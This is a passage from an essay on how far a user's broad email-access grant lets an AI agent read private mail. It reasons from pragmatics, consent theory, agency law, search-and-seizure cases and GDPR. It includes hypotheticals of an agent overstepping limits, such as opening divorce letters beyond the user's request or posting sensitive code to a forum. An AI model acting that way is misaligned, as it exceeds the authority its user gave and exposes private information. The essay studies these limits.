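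The reader first has to rule out other explanations. The teacher isn't refusing to cooperate, because he wouldn't have written at all, and he isn't short of information, because the student is his own pupil. In another of Grice's examples, someone planning a trip asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France." That reply is also less informative than it should be, but here the listener concludes that the speaker doesn't know the town.

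Maya's grant is more like the vague address than the reference. She didn't exclude the letters, but Gmail gave her no way to. According to *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026), a widespread view is that listeners interpret a speaker's words by looking for an explanation that makes them unsurprising. Maya's wish for an agent that can find things in her mail already makes her click unsurprising, so explaining it doesn't require a further wish about the letters.

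Swanson (2016), in *Omissive Implicature*, extends Grice's approach to things people leave unsaid. On his account, a person who omits to say something may convey that she lacked sufficient reason, all things considered, to say it, while leaving open why. He describes diners who would all like hot sauce, but none wants to be the one who sends the waiter on a special trip. When the waiter asks if they need anything else, their silence eventually makes it common ground that they don't. Swanson finds the slogan "Silence is consent" plausible where people could feasibly have dissented, and clearly wrong where someone coerced them into silence. Nobody coerced Maya, but the trouble of setting up a second account is a sufficient reason for saying nothing, just as the waiter's trip was for the diners.

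Experiments suggest that listeners consider the cost to the speaker of sending a clearer message. *Cost-Based Pragmatic Inference about Referential Expressions* reports three experiments using an artificial language in which some messages were ambiguous. Listeners read less into an ambiguous message when the speaker could have sent an unambiguous one, but gradually more as the unambiguous one became more costly. An agent that interpreted grants this way would consider how hard it would have been to give a narrower one before deciding what a broad grant meant.

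Maya connected her mail before she had given the agent any task, which is closer to lending someone a toolbox than to handing over a part during a repair. The repair comparison comes from Grice, who also applied his principles outside conversation. If he is mending a car and needs four screws, he expects his helper to hand him four, not two or six. This example seems to favor the developer, because by that standard someone who hands over a whole mailbox must think the agent needs all of it. But the helper can judge what is needed because he knows which stage the repair has reached.

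Maya's click differs from a remark in conversation. For Grice, a speaker who implies something expects her hearer to be able to work it out. Maya's click went to her mail provider's server, in words the provider had written, and she didn't expect anyone to infer anything from it. An objection to Grice in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* applies even more strongly to grants. Someone who says that some athletes smoke hasn't made countless stronger statements, such as that several do or that 13% do, but doesn't thereby deny them all. Maya likewise didn't make countless narrower grants, such as one that excluded messages from before 2019 or one that excluded messages from her sister, and it would be absurd to assume she had a considered view about each.

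### Reading an objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies similar reasoning to reward functions, the formulas engineers write to score a robot's behavior. The robot acts to get a high score. In the paper's example, an engineer expects her robot to encounter only grass and dirt, so she writes a function that rewards it for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then comes to a patch of lava. Her function contains no useful information about lava, so a robot that followed it literally might drive straight in.

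Their alternative is to treat the function as an observation about what Alice wants, made with a particular environment in mind. The model assumes that

Pr(written function | true aims) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward in the intended environment),

so Alice is likelier to write a function the better the resulting behavior would suit her true aims in the places she was thinking of. None of those places contained lava. A function that penalized lava would have produced exactly the same behavior there, so the robot has no grounds for concluding that she doesn't care about it. It works out a range of aims she might have and picks a route that does well even on the worst of them. In simulated maps with lava on about 5% of the ground, robots that reasoned this way drove into it less often than literal ones.

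Maya's letters correspond to the lava. When she connected her mailbox, she was probably thinking of appointments and deliveries. Access without the letters would have served those tasks equally well, so their inclusion in her grant isn't evidence that she is content to have them read. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to Grice's, with the designer as the speaker. They also acknowledge that a robot this cautious will avoid an unexpected pot of gold along with the lava. Similarly, Maya's agent would not open the letter with the court date that clashes with her new dental appointment. They propose that the robot ask the designer follow-up questions.

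The analogy is imperfect, mostly in ways that make Maya's grant weaker evidence of intent than Alice's function. A reward function gives a robot a goal, but an agent with full access to a mailbox has none until Maya asks for something. Her request is therefore closer to Alice's function, and her grant corresponds to the ground the robot is able to drive on. Alice also chose from many possible functions, while Maya chose between two buttons. The robot knows which environment Alice had in mind, but there is no record of what Maya had in mind when she chose.

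Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model Alice's mistakes as random and leave systematically biased ones to later work. Mistakes in access grants are biased toward giving too much access, because users notice and correct only the grants that are too narrow. An agent that assumed grants were equally likely to be too broad or too narrow would overestimate how much its users want it to see.

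## What implied consent covers

People can permit things they don't want, so weak evidence about what Maya wants doesn't settle what she has permitted. Bolinger's *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* gives the example of a host who lets someone he dislikes come to his party. Maya consented to something when she connected her mailbox, and a developer might argue that this permitted the agent to read her solicitor's letters, even if she didn't want it to. Whether that is right depends on the scope of her consent, which is the set of actions it permits.

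### "She would not have minded"

Maya would give express consent if she typed "you may read my solicitor's letters", but people often imply consent through conduct instead. Tom Dougherty's *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence* (2018) mentions passengers who shuffle along a seat to show that someone else may sit down. Suppose instead that a passenger is asleep with her bag on the next seat, and a newcomer moves the bag and sits down. He may have correctly predicted that she would have agreed if he had woken her, but her consent is only hypothetical because she has done nothing to give it.

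In *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, Ichikawa (2022) retells another of Dougherty's cases, about an anarchist who is happy for other people to use her car but has never told anyone. A stranger breaks into it, goes for a ride and brings it back. Ichikawa agrees with Dougherty that the stranger acted without her consent, so private willingness isn't enough for consent.

Some philosophers think consent is entirely mental. They might count the anarchist's willingness as consent, but they couldn't count Maya's. The version of this view that Manson (2016) finds most plausible in *Permissive consent* treats consent as a mental act of waiving one's right to object, so a mere disposition to agree doesn't qualify. Maya wasn't thinking about her solicitor when she asked about the dentist, so she performed no such act, and the agent has no consent to rely on even under the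 theory most open to unspoken consent.

Bolinger explains why an actual act of consent matters by imagining a world without consent, in which surgery is permissible whenever the patient stably wants it. Arnold asks Beth to operate on him. If he is wrong about what he wants, Beth will have seriously wronged him despite his sincere request, so she might reasonably decline. Consent lets Arnold take that risk on himself, so Beth doesn't violate his rights even if he has misjudged his own desires. An agent that opens the letters on a guess that Maya won't mind is in the same position as Beth in the world without consent, because Maya has done nothing to take on the risk that the guess is wrong.

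A person can also consent to something she would have refused had she known more. In a reference article also titled *The Scope of Consent*, Manson describes someone who agrees to casual sex with a man who then pesters her for weeks. She would have refused had she known he would do this, but she did consent.

If Maya has given some consent, the agent can still use predictions of what she would say about an action to help interpret what she meant.

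### Three accounts of scope

Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, compares three accounts of what determines which actions a person's consent permits. In a review of the book, Woodard illustrates the accounts with a friend who has permission to stay in her summer home and would like to bring a dog.

On the mental account, the friend may bring the dog if the owner intends to release her from the duty not to bring it. The argument for this account is that consent matters because it gives people autonomy, or control over their own moral boundaries. Controlling whether you consent matters little unless you also control what you consent to. People have the most control when deciding to consent is enough to give it, since having to communicate the decision is a further burden.

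On the successful communication account, the owner must intend to permit the dog, and the friend must understand that intention. Its defenders argue that consent is supposed to give the owner control over what other people do. If the friend brings the dog without realizing that she has permission, the owner's decision has not influenced her behavior.

Dougherty rejects both. Suppose the owner says "Please, bring your dog!" because she thinks the dog is a golden retriever, but it is a Labrador. She never intended to permit a Labrador, and may have privately wanted to keep Labradors out, but her friend still seems entitled to bring the dog. Unread messages are a problem for the communication account. Bromwich (2023), in a review with the same title as the book, describes an owner who leaves a note saying that a friend may borrow her car. If consent requires understanding, the owner hasn't consented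 until the friend reads the note, which Dougherty finds counterintuitive. Bromwich is more sympathetic to the requirement. If the note has slipped behind a shelf, the friend has no good reason to think she may take the car, and she couldn't defend taking it by citing a note she had never seen.

On Dougherty's evidential account, consent is a deliberate expression of will, and its scope depends on the evidence about how to interpret that expression. Dougherty argues that consent matters because the person who receives it can cite it to justify her behavior to the person who gave it. For example, a friend can cite an owner's invitation but not the owner's private thoughts.

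People can express their will by giving permission or by telling someone to do something. In Ichikawa's example, someone who asks a friend to walk her dog has consented to him taking the dog out of her house. On this account, Maya has consented twice, first by approving the connection and then by asking for the date of her appointment.

### The Due Diligence Principle

Dougherty turns the evidential account into a principle with three conditions, which Ichikawa quotes in full. In slightly simpler words, an action falls within the scope of a person's consent at a given time if and only if:

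1. she consents at that time, or she consented earlier and hasn't withdrawn her consent;
2. the available reliable evidence gives enough support to the view that she means her consent to apply to this action; and
3. the enhanced reliable evidence gives enough support to that view as well.

Evidence is *reliable* if both the giver and the receiver of consent must reasonably accept that it bears on how to interpret the consent. It can include conventions, the context and what the receiver knows about the giver, and no kind of evidence automatically outranks the others. Woodard explains that *available* evidence can include things the receiver hasn't noticed, and *enhanced* evidence includes whatever she has a duty to find out. How much support an interpretation needs depends on the stakes. For example, when a patient agrees to a procedure in faltering English, the doctor has to take extra steps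 to find out what the patient means.

The first condition allows old consent to remain in force, but the other two limit what it still covers. Manson imagines someone who answers a request for a kiss with "Oh yes, darling, do!" The other person then leaves and comes back twenty years later to claim it. She never withdrew her consent, but there is hardly any evidence that she meant it to apply after so long. Maya's token may also keep working for years, but that shows at most that she hasn't withdrawn her consent. The agent still needs evidence that her consent applies to what it is about to do.

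The second and third conditions rule out different excuses. Suppose an agent opens a letter without asking, and its developer argues that nothing the agent had seen suggested an objection. Under the third condition, that argument fails if the agent had a duty to ask and Maya would have said no. If the developer argues instead that Maya would have said yes, the argument may still fail under the second condition, which also requires the evidence the agent already had to be good enough.

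The best evidence about whether Maya wants an email opened may be in the email itself. An agent with access to her whole mailbox can easily retrieve that evidence, but only by opening the email, which is the action that needs her consent. The agent therefore has to rely on other evidence, such as the sender's name, the subject line, her request and her answers to its questions.

### What Maya permitted

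Maya permitted the agent to read the dental practice's message when she connected her mailbox, even if the practice hadn't sent it yet and she couldn't have had it in mind. Manson explains how this is possible with the example of a patient who lets a clinician take blood without knowing that the syringe comes from Scotland. If people could permit only the features of an action they know about, nobody could permit anything, because every action has countless features that nobody has considered.

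Manson's solution is that the patient needs to have in mind only what makes the action wrong without consent. People need permission to puncture someone's skin, but not to use Scottish equipment. The normative scope of consent, meaning what it makes permissible, can therefore be wider than what the giver had in mind. It can also be narrower. If one owner of a shared item lends it out without knowing that the co-owner has sold it, she is trying to give a permission that she no longer has the power to give. Similarly, if the solicitor's letters contain confidential details about Maya's husband, Maya can waive her own objection to the agent reading them, but not any right of his.

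Consent can be broad without being unlimited. A person who donates a blood sample for medical research can permit studies that nobody has thought of yet, but she hasn't permitted the researchers to sell her data or give it to the police.

The developer could reply that Maya's consent was broad too, and that the solicitor's letters are just more messages she didn't have in mind. Background norms alone don't answer this, since people need her permission to read any of her mail. The difference between the two cases has to lie in what she intended. Presumably she meant the agent to use her mail for the tasks she gave it, and she communicated no more than that by connecting the mailbox and making the request. Her granting access to the whole mailbox doesn't support a wider reading, because her provider offered no narrower option. On all three accounts, then, the letters fall outside her consent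 when she asks about the dentist, but within it when she asks next week what the solicitor wants her to sign.

### Cases that separate the accounts

The three accounts agree on some hard cases but not on others.

| Case | Intention | Successful communication | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A host tells a guest to make herself at home, and she reads his diary | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| A friend borrows a car and enters it in a demolition derby | Outside | Outside | Outside |
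| Maya ticks the "Solicitor" folder by mistake and asks for a summary of every folder she has ticked | Outside | Outside | Probably inside |
| Maya means the agent to check her letters for a clash of dates but says so unclearly, and it opens them without asking | Inside | Inside only if it understood her | Outside |

A host who tells a guest to make himself at home isn't inviting him to read the host's diary. People do read diaries in their own homes, but everyone involved knows what hosts usually mean. Manson observes that a shopkeeper who hears "five red apples" doesn't need to check whether the customer wants the apples thrown at him. People rely on shared background knowledge, so anyone who wants something unusual should say so. A host who doesn't want guests to use a particular mug should therefore mention it, but he doesn't need to mention his diary. Maya's wish to keep her divorce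 from an agent looking for a dental appointment is ordinary, like the host's wish about his diary. But conventions about agents are much newer than conventions about guests, so an agent has less shared background to rely on and more reason to ask.

Bromwich says that a friend who borrows her new car may run errands in it but may not enter it in a demolition derby. The Minnesota Supreme Court (1937) similarly thought it obvious that implied consent to use a car would not have covered the driver's own fishing trip. The accounts lead to different conclusions if the owner agreed to lend the car only because she falsely believed it wouldn't start. On the mental account, her friend lacks consent even for the errands, since she never meant him to drive it. Manson has a similar case in which an employee insincerely offers her boss a ride on a motorcycle that she thinks is broken. He finds it hard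 to see how the boss wrongs her by accepting.

Mistaken ticks are more difficult, because Maya could make two kinds of mistake. She might tick "Solicitor" deliberately, thinking that the folder contains only papers from an old house purchase. That resembles the invitation to bring the Labrador, and on the evidential account her consent covers the folder. Or she might have meant to tick "Solar panels" and hit the line below. Dougherty holds that nobody can consent by accident, although people can be wrong about how far their consent extends. If each tick is a separate act of consent, she gives no permission by slipping. If she consents by pressing "Allow" at the end, she did that deliberately, and the stray tick affects only the scope of her consent. On the evidence available to the agent, the folder would then fall within that scope.

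Woodard objects to this difference between giving consent and setting its scope. She asks why a person should need control over whether she consents if she can lack control over what her consent covers, and suggests that Dougherty could accept accidental consent. Dougherty admits that the result would be more unified but resists it, arguing that nobody could justify sexual activity by appealing to another person's negligent behavior. Accidental consent is easier to accept when someone ticks the wrong folder, particularly if she can untick it before the agent reads anything. Whether or not the tick counts as consent, the agent is not to blame if it had no sign of a mistake.

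### Whether checking is part of consent

Ichikawa thinks Dougherty goes wrong on the last case in the table. In his version, a man asks to meet a few friends in someone's back yard the next day. The owner nods and starts to answer, but a passing train drowns out most of the words, and then the owner rushes off. The man should think he probably has permission, though he can't be sure. By the Due Diligence Principle, his evidence isn't good enough, so the owner's consent doesn't cover the gathering, even if the drowned-out words were an enthusiastic yes.

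Ichikawa says that the owner did consent, and that the man has a separate duty to make sure. If he goes ahead without checking, he treats the owner's rights carelessly but doesn't violate them. Dougherty's principle also has a strange consequence for the patient with faltering English. The doctor might learn enough about how the patient speaks for the evidence to clearly support the reading that the patient agreed to a biopsy. The principle implies that the patient's consent would then start to cover the biopsy, although the patient has done nothing new.

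Dougherty could answer that the doctor's position has changed. Before investigating, the doctor couldn't have justified the biopsy to the patient by citing what the patient had said, but afterwards the doctor could. If consent is what provides that justification, its scope may change with the evidence. This view is consistent, but it's more natural to say the doctor has discovered what the patient had already permitted.

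Ichikawa develops the objection with an example about prejudice. Suppose many patients in a district object to doctors with foreign degrees. On Dougherty's account, a doctor with a foreign degree would have to find out each patient's attitude or else operate without consent, even on patients who don't mind. Some users dislike particular AI companies, and it would be odd if an agent had to ask about this before Maya's request could cover its reading of a dental reminder. Dougherty could borrow Manson's point that people ought to announce unusual restrictions, so silence is good evidence that they have none. This helps with rare objections but less with common ones, and Ichikawa's example depends on the prejudice being common.

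Both views give an agent a reason to check. In the 2018 paper, Dougherty defends a duty to investigate a sexual partner's willingness that doesn't depend on any particular theory of consent, and a similar duty makes sense for private letters. The views differ in how they classify an agent that skipped the check and happened to be right. Dougherty's view implies that the agent acted without consent, while Ichikawa's implies that it had consent but was reckless, so a developer recording incidents would list it as a near miss.

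### Whether consent needs communication

Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, reply to Dougherty's earlier argument that consent requires both an attitude and its communication. They agree with him that a promise doesn't exist until someone communicates it, but hold that consent is just an attitude. If they are right, the evidential account is wrong too, because it requires behavior that expresses the giver's will. On this mental view, words and gestures are evidence of consent, and they affect whether the receiver deserves blame. If Maya has silently decided that the agent may read a letter, then on this view the agent doesn't wrong her by opening it, though the agent may be at fault for acting without evidence.

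Part of Alexander and colleagues' case concerns how the criminal law should treat sex without consent. According to Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, they compare a man whose partner is willing but hasn't communicated it with a man whose partner is unwilling. If consent requires communication, both men knowingly act without it, and Alexander and colleagues infer that Dougherty must treat them as equally culpable. Dougherty replies that whether an action is permissible is a separate question from how bad it is. Stealing a pear and committing murder are both impermissible, but they are not equally bad. Likewise, acting without consent is much worse when it is also against the other person's will.

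The same distinction applies to the claim that Maya would not have minded. If true, it can show that opening the letter was a minor wrong, but not that she consented.

Manson's objection to the mental view is harder to answer. A woman has privately decided that a suitor may kiss her hand, but because a wealthier suitor is watching, she says "No, you may not" and plans to explain later. The first man kisses her hand anyway. On the mental view, he doesn't wrong her, but Manson thinks he plainly does, because she explicitly refused. Similarly, Maya might untick "Solicitor" because her sister is looking over her shoulder, even though she wouldn't mind the agent reading the folder. If the agent read it anyway, her private attitude would be a poor defense.

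In *Defective Normative Powers*, Renzo (2022) offers a compromise. A father watching a security camera sees his estranged son about to take money from his car. The father can't contact him and doesn't want him to become a thief, so he silently decides to let him have the money. Renzo thinks this decision has some effect, because people have an interest in controlling whether others wrong them. But the person who receives consent also has an interest in knowing what he may do. Renzo therefore reserves full consent for cases in which the receiver is sensitive to the giver's state of mind. Otherwise the consent is defective, and something is still owed, such as an apology or an explanation.

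An agent that opens everything it can reach isn't responding to Maya's state of mind in any ordinary sense, because it would open the letters whatever she had decided. Renzo's view implies that someone owes her an explanation even if she had in fact decided to allow it.

### Scope, blame and guidance

Woodard's other objections are about applying the Due Diligence Principle. A person has to weigh conventions, context, history and personality against the stakes and the burden of investigating, and also judge what evidence both sides must reasonably accept. Dougherty doesn't define "reasonable". Many of these facts are already settled in the book's examples, but people in real disputes disagree about them. Bromwich makes much the same complaint, and quotes Dougherty's concession that reasonable acceptance does "a lot of heavy lifting".

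The best reply to Woodard's complaint is that a principle can correctly identify what fixes the scope of consent without being a convenient way to work it out. The receiver can often simply ask instead. But the complaint still stands for a judge or developer who has to decide afterwards whether an agent went too far, because by then it is too late to ask.

She also suspects that the principle conflates what a person consented to with whether someone else could permissibly act on that person's apparent consent. A defender of the mental account could say that the owner of the summer home never consented to a Labrador, and that her friend is merely blameless for bringing one.

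But someone can be blameless without having permission. Bolinger notes that a person who violates another's rights through an innocent mistake may still owe compensation. If the friend has only an excuse, the owner has a legitimate complaint about a Labrador she invited, which seems wrong. If Maya's mistaken tick gave the agent permission, she bears the consequences of her slip, but if it gave the agent only an excuse, the developer might owe her something. Here it's much less clear which is right. Woodard says her intuitions about Dougherty's cases are often too coarse to tell a failure of consent from some other fault, and many people would probably have the same trouble with a tick in the wrong box.

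### An agent that can ask

The agent can't observe Maya's intentions directly, so a developer who accepted the mental account would have to build an agent that relied on evidence. It would behave almost exactly like one built on Dougherty's account. Both would open the dental practice's message and leave the solicitor's letters closed. If Maya asked whether a new appointment suited her, and one of the letters might contain the date of a court hearing, both would ask her before opening it. Neither would treat the token as consent to everything in the mailbox. The accounts differ mainly in what they imply once something has gone wrong, such as whether the agent had permission or only an excuse, and whether a lucky guess wronged her.

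Asking Maya can shape her consent as well as reveal consent she has already given. Manson points out that people clarify and negotiate the scope of consent as they talk. For example, someone who asks to borrow a camera for a week may be told that the owner needs it back in five days. The agent could likewise ask to search the solicitor's letters only for the hearing date. If Maya agreed, her consent would be express and narrow.

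This works only if she reads the question. Many users of coding agents approve requests by habit, and most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. If Maya approves a request for the letters without reading it, the accounts differ again. On the mental and communication accounts, she hasn't permitted the agent to read them, because she never formed the intention. On the evidential account, deliberately pressing a button under a clear question would normally be enough. But a developer who knows how often people approve without reading must reasonably accept that this affects what her click means. Because these are divorce letters, the third condition may then require better evidence than a click, such as a typed answer.

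## Authority limited by its purpose

Courts regularly have to decide what a permission covered. In several areas of law, they ask what a reasonable person would have understood the permission to be for. Authority limited to that purpose is purpose-bound. If Maya's agent has purpose-bound authority, her question about the dentist limits what it may open, even though her access grant doesn't.

### Actual and apparent authority

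The law of agency governs what a human agent may do for a principal. Its standard American summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, whose main rules appear in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when she acts, she reasonably believes that the principal wishes her to act that way, and her belief accords with what the principal has conveyed to her. An assistant who received the office keys in January therefore still needs a reason in June to think her employer wants her to open a particular room.

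Under section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reprints, an agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words and conduct designate or imply, as well as acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". The casebook calls authority for these additional acts implied authority. For example, an agent whose task is to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but may not sell a house.

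If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning applies, even if other people use the word differently. Otherwise, the agent should interpret the principal as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context and its duties to the principal. So if Maya has told her agent that "my mail" never includes messages about the divorce, a connection screen that offers "all mail" doesn't change what she means.

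Principals can't spell out every step, so human agents need some implied authority to act. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine an employer who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for an overnight courier, although two other services cost $100 and $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to spend the $150, because the matter was urgent and the employer left the method open. The assistant also had complete access to the document, but few people would treat that as authority to study its contents.

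Courts draw similar lines. Desai and Riedl cite a 1999 case in which authority to hire workers for a chicken-processing plant in a remote place included authority to arrange their housing and transport. Recruits for a remote plant need somewhere to live. Open Casebook describes a 2018 case in which a lawyer who advised a client on tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement that came with the client's hospital admission form. The court held that the lawyer had no authority to sign it. The lawyer's work for the client had nothing to do with giving up the right to sue a hospital.

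Apparent authority protects outsiders who deal with an agent. Under section 2.03, it exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Suppose Maya tells the dental practice that her agent handles her bookings, but privately tells the agent not to book anything over £100. If the agent books a £180 treatment, the practice can probably hold her to the booking, because it couldn't have known about the limit. The agent did know about the limit, so it exceeded its actual authority.

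Maya's token is much more like apparent authority than actual authority. Her mail provider can reasonably honor a request that carries the token, because she approved the connection herself. The provider therefore does nothing wrong when it releases the solicitor's letters, but her approval doesn't show that the agent was entitled to request them. Under section 3.11, apparent authority can also outlast actual authority, just as a token can keep working after the task is finished.

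### Where agency law fits badly

These rules concern people, and Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on agency that a computer program can't be an agent in law, even when it serves as an intermediary. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, says the same of European law, which treats an AI agent as a technical means of expressing someone's will. Rida adds that the agent's click still binds the user only within the authority the user gave it, subject to apparent authority.

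Desai and Riedl use agency law to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet. They don't want courts to apply it directly to software. Kolt (2026) also uses agency law to describe problems with AI agents, such as discretionary authority and loyalty, but warns that the usual remedies for human agents may fail. A human assistant who oversteps can lose her job or have to pay her own costs. Those threats don't deter software, so people have to build the limits into it or enforce them from outside.

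The definition of actual authority in Section 2.01 is also hard to apply to reading. It covers actions with "legal consequences for the principal", such as signing a contract, and opening a letter doesn't commit Maya to anything. A lawyer might reply that reading private letters without permission can itself be a legal wrong, so permission to read them does have legal consequences. That reply may work, but it stretches a rule ordinarily used to decide when an agent's acts bind the principal.

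The duties that human agents owe are easier to apply to reading. Section 8.09 requires an agent to act only within her actual authority and to follow the principal's lawful instructions. Section 8.05 forbids the agent to use the principal's property or confidential information for her own purposes or a third party's. If the company behind Maya's agent used her solicitor's letters to choose advertisements, it would be doing what section 8.05 forbids. But an agent that opened the letters while looking for Maya's dental appointment would be acting for her, even if it did so badly. Section 8.05 therefore doesn't help Maya much, because she needs a rule that also distinguishes one of her own purposes from another.

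Her click wouldn't excuse the advertising either. Under section 8.06, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach the duty of loyalty, but only if the agent acts in good faith and discloses the facts that would affect her judgment. The consent must also cover either a specific act or acts of a specified type that she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. A button marked "full access" doesn't specify any such act or disclose the company's plans.

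The duty of loyalty also weakens the argument that Maya could have narrowed the grant and chose not to. Desai and Riedl explain that this duty is meant to spare principals from listing everything an agent may and may not do. If an agent treated everything Maya hadn't excluded as permitted, she would have to write that list. They find no counterpart to the duty in current computer science, and argue that developers should include it when they train agents to act on human values.

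### What counts as incidental

Maya asked for a date and left the method to the agent. The agent has to find the right message before it can open it, so searching the whole mailbox by keyword is incidental to her request. The search also covers the solicitor's letters, and the results might show the solicitor's name and a line about dental insurance. The agent would then learn a little about the divorce, but only as a by-product of a step that any reasonable user would expect.

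An act isn't incidental to a task just because it might help. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a programmer asks an agent to diagnose an error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the correct fix, but it also uses the programmer's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The agent needs to read the forum to do what the programmer asked. Posting might bring a better answer, but the programmer hasn't authorized the agent to speak for him.

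Maya's request becomes harder if the search finds nothing. The practice may have changed its name, so the agent could reasonably try "hygienist" or the dentist's surname, and open a message from an unfamiliar sender that looks like a reminder. If that fails, the only option left may be to open every message she has. One could argue that this is now "necessary", since the task can't succeed without it.

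That reading leaves out the rest of section 2.02, which ties authority to the agent's reasonable understanding of what the principal has conveyed and wants to achieve. Desai and Riedl quote an official comment under which an agent who doesn't reasonably believe the principal has consented to an act has no actual authority to do it. Most people would presumably rather hear that the agent couldn't find their dental appointment than have it read their divorce correspondence. The agent can also ask Maya for the practice's new name, which she could give in a few seconds.

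Authority can also end during a task. Once the agent has the date, opening more messages no longer serves Maya's request. Under section 3.09, authority also ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer assent. Suppose Maya told the agent a year ago to summarize all her new mail every morning, and the solicitor's letters have just started to arrive. The wording of her instruction covers the letters, but the agent now has good reason to ask whether she still wants every message included.

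### A paper bag and a locked briefcase

American cases on police searches concern looking itself, so the problem about legal consequences doesn't arise. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the state, and a search is usually reasonable if the person consented to it. When someone has consented, courts have to decide how much the consent covered.

In *Florida v. Jimeno*, a 1991 U.S. Supreme Court case, a police officer overheard Enio Jimeno arranging what sounded like a drug deal on a public telephone. The officer followed Jimeno's car, stopped it for a traffic offense, said he suspected it contained drugs and asked to search it. Jimeno agreed. The officer opened a folded paper bag on the car's floor and found a kilogram of cocaine. The Florida courts excluded the cocaine from evidence because Jimeno had agreed to a search of the car but not specifically of the bag.

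The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. It asked what a typical reasonable person would have understood from the exchange between Jimeno and the officer. The majority said that the "expressed object" of a search generally defines its scope. The officer had said he was looking for drugs, and people usually carry drugs in a container, so Jimeno's general consent covered the bag. But the majority thought it very likely unreasonable to treat consent to search a trunk as consent to break open a locked briefcase inside.

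Maya's question also has an expressed object, the date of her appointment. Under the Court's test, the agent may open a message from the dental practice even if its subject line is only "Hello from the team". A reasonable person wouldn't think she was inviting the agent to search the solicitor's letters.

The possibility of finding something is only part of what a reasonable person would consider when deciding how far consent extends. The locked briefcase might have held drugs too, but the majority thought the consent probably didn't cover it. The chance that almost any email could mention a dental appointment is therefore not enough to let the agent open the whole mailbox, although a developer might cite the paper bag to argue that it is.

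One token opens all of Maya's emails, so none of them is locked separately. Justice Marshall argued in his dissent that people put things in containers to keep them private, and that a paper bag deserves as much protection as a locked briefcase. He also thought the majority's reasoning would justify too much. Reasonable people know that couriers sometimes hide drugs on their bodies, but a driver who agrees to a search of the car hasn't agreed to a body search. In a mailbox, the sender's name can show that a message is private, as the container does in Marshall's argument. A message from a divorce lawyer, for example, is private whether or not any software protects it.

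Marshall's remedy was for the officer to ask again before opening the bag, so the driver could say whether the consent covered it. Asking again is a good rule for an agent about to open the solicitor's letters but a poor one for every email, since users who see constant prompts tend to approve them without reading.

The comparison with the police is imperfect. The majority relied partly on the community's interest in encouraging consent to searches that produce evidence of crime. The public has no similar interest in an agent reading Maya's mail, which favors interpreting her consent more narrowly than Jimeno's. But the agent works for her, and she would probably let it open many things that she would never show a police officer, which favors a broader interpretation.

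### The visitor at the front door

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida v. Jardines* (2013) concerned a front porch that anyone could enter. The police had an unverified tip that Joelis Jardines was growing marijuana at home. Two detectives walked up to his front door with a drug-sniffing dog, which sniffed the base of the door and sat down to signal that it had found the source of the smell. The police used the dog's signal to obtain a warrant and found the plants.

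The Court voted five to four to uphold the exclusion of the plants from evidence. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that custom gives visitors an implied license to come up the path, knock, wait briefly and leave. That license does not cover a forensic investigation. A license, whether express or implied, is limited "not only to a particular area but also to ...". In Scalia's example, a driver lets an officer check the trunk for a body, but the officer may not then rummage through it for drugs.

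In the trunk example, the driver willingly opened the trunk, and the officer can physically reach everything in it. Only the purpose of the search determines whether it is permitted. Similarly, Maya's access grant determines which area the agent can enter, and her request sets the purpose. If the agent opens the solicitor's letters to find her dental appointment, it is using access she gave it, but not for the purpose she gave it for.

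The majority judged the detectives' purpose by their behavior. The state had argued that an officer's private motives don't matter, and Scalia answered that bringing the dog to the porch objectively revealed a purpose to search. Courts or developers could assess an agent the same way without deciding whether software has intentions. If a log shows that the agent found the appointment and then opened six letters from the solicitor, opening the letters wasn't part of finding the appointment.

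A visitor may also notice things while doing what the license allows. The majority accepted that police may knock on a door in the hope of learning something from the person who answers. So the agent does nothing wrong if it sees the solicitor's name while searching for the dentist, but seeing the name doesn't give it permission to open the letter.

In his dissent in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), Alito argued that the law of trespass generally lets the public use a front path and stay briefly, whether or not they intend to speak to anyone. People who deliver mail or flyers do this every day. His version of the license to approach a house is easier to check, because an observer only has to see where a visitor goes and how long he stays. Scalia objected that it would let the police stand on the path and look through the windows with binoculars. Mail carriers show that "speaking to the occupant"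 is too narrow a description of the path's purpose, but a description broad enough to include them, such as ordinary dealings with the household, still does not cover bringing a drug-sniffing dog.

### Purpose limitation in data protection law

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, explicitly limits what organizations do with personal data according to its purpose. Article 5(1)(b) requires them to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes, a principle called purpose limitation. Article 5(1)(c) adds data minimization, which restricts them to the data they need for the purpose. The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal or household activity, so these duties fall mainly on the company that provides Maya's agent rather than on Maya.

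An organization may sometimes use data for a new purpose. If it has neither the person's consent nor a suitable law to rely on, the new purpose must be compatible with the old one, and Article 6(4) of the European Union regulation lists five factors for deciding whether it is. Suppose Maya asks what the solicitor wants her to sign, and the agent reads the letters and stores a summary. The company could later use that summary in different ways.

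| Factor | Reminding Maya of the deadline for signing | Choosing advertisements for Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Close, because the deadline concerns the document she asked about | None that she would recognize |
| Context and relationship | The agent is helping the person who asked it for help | The company is using her request to make money from advertisers |
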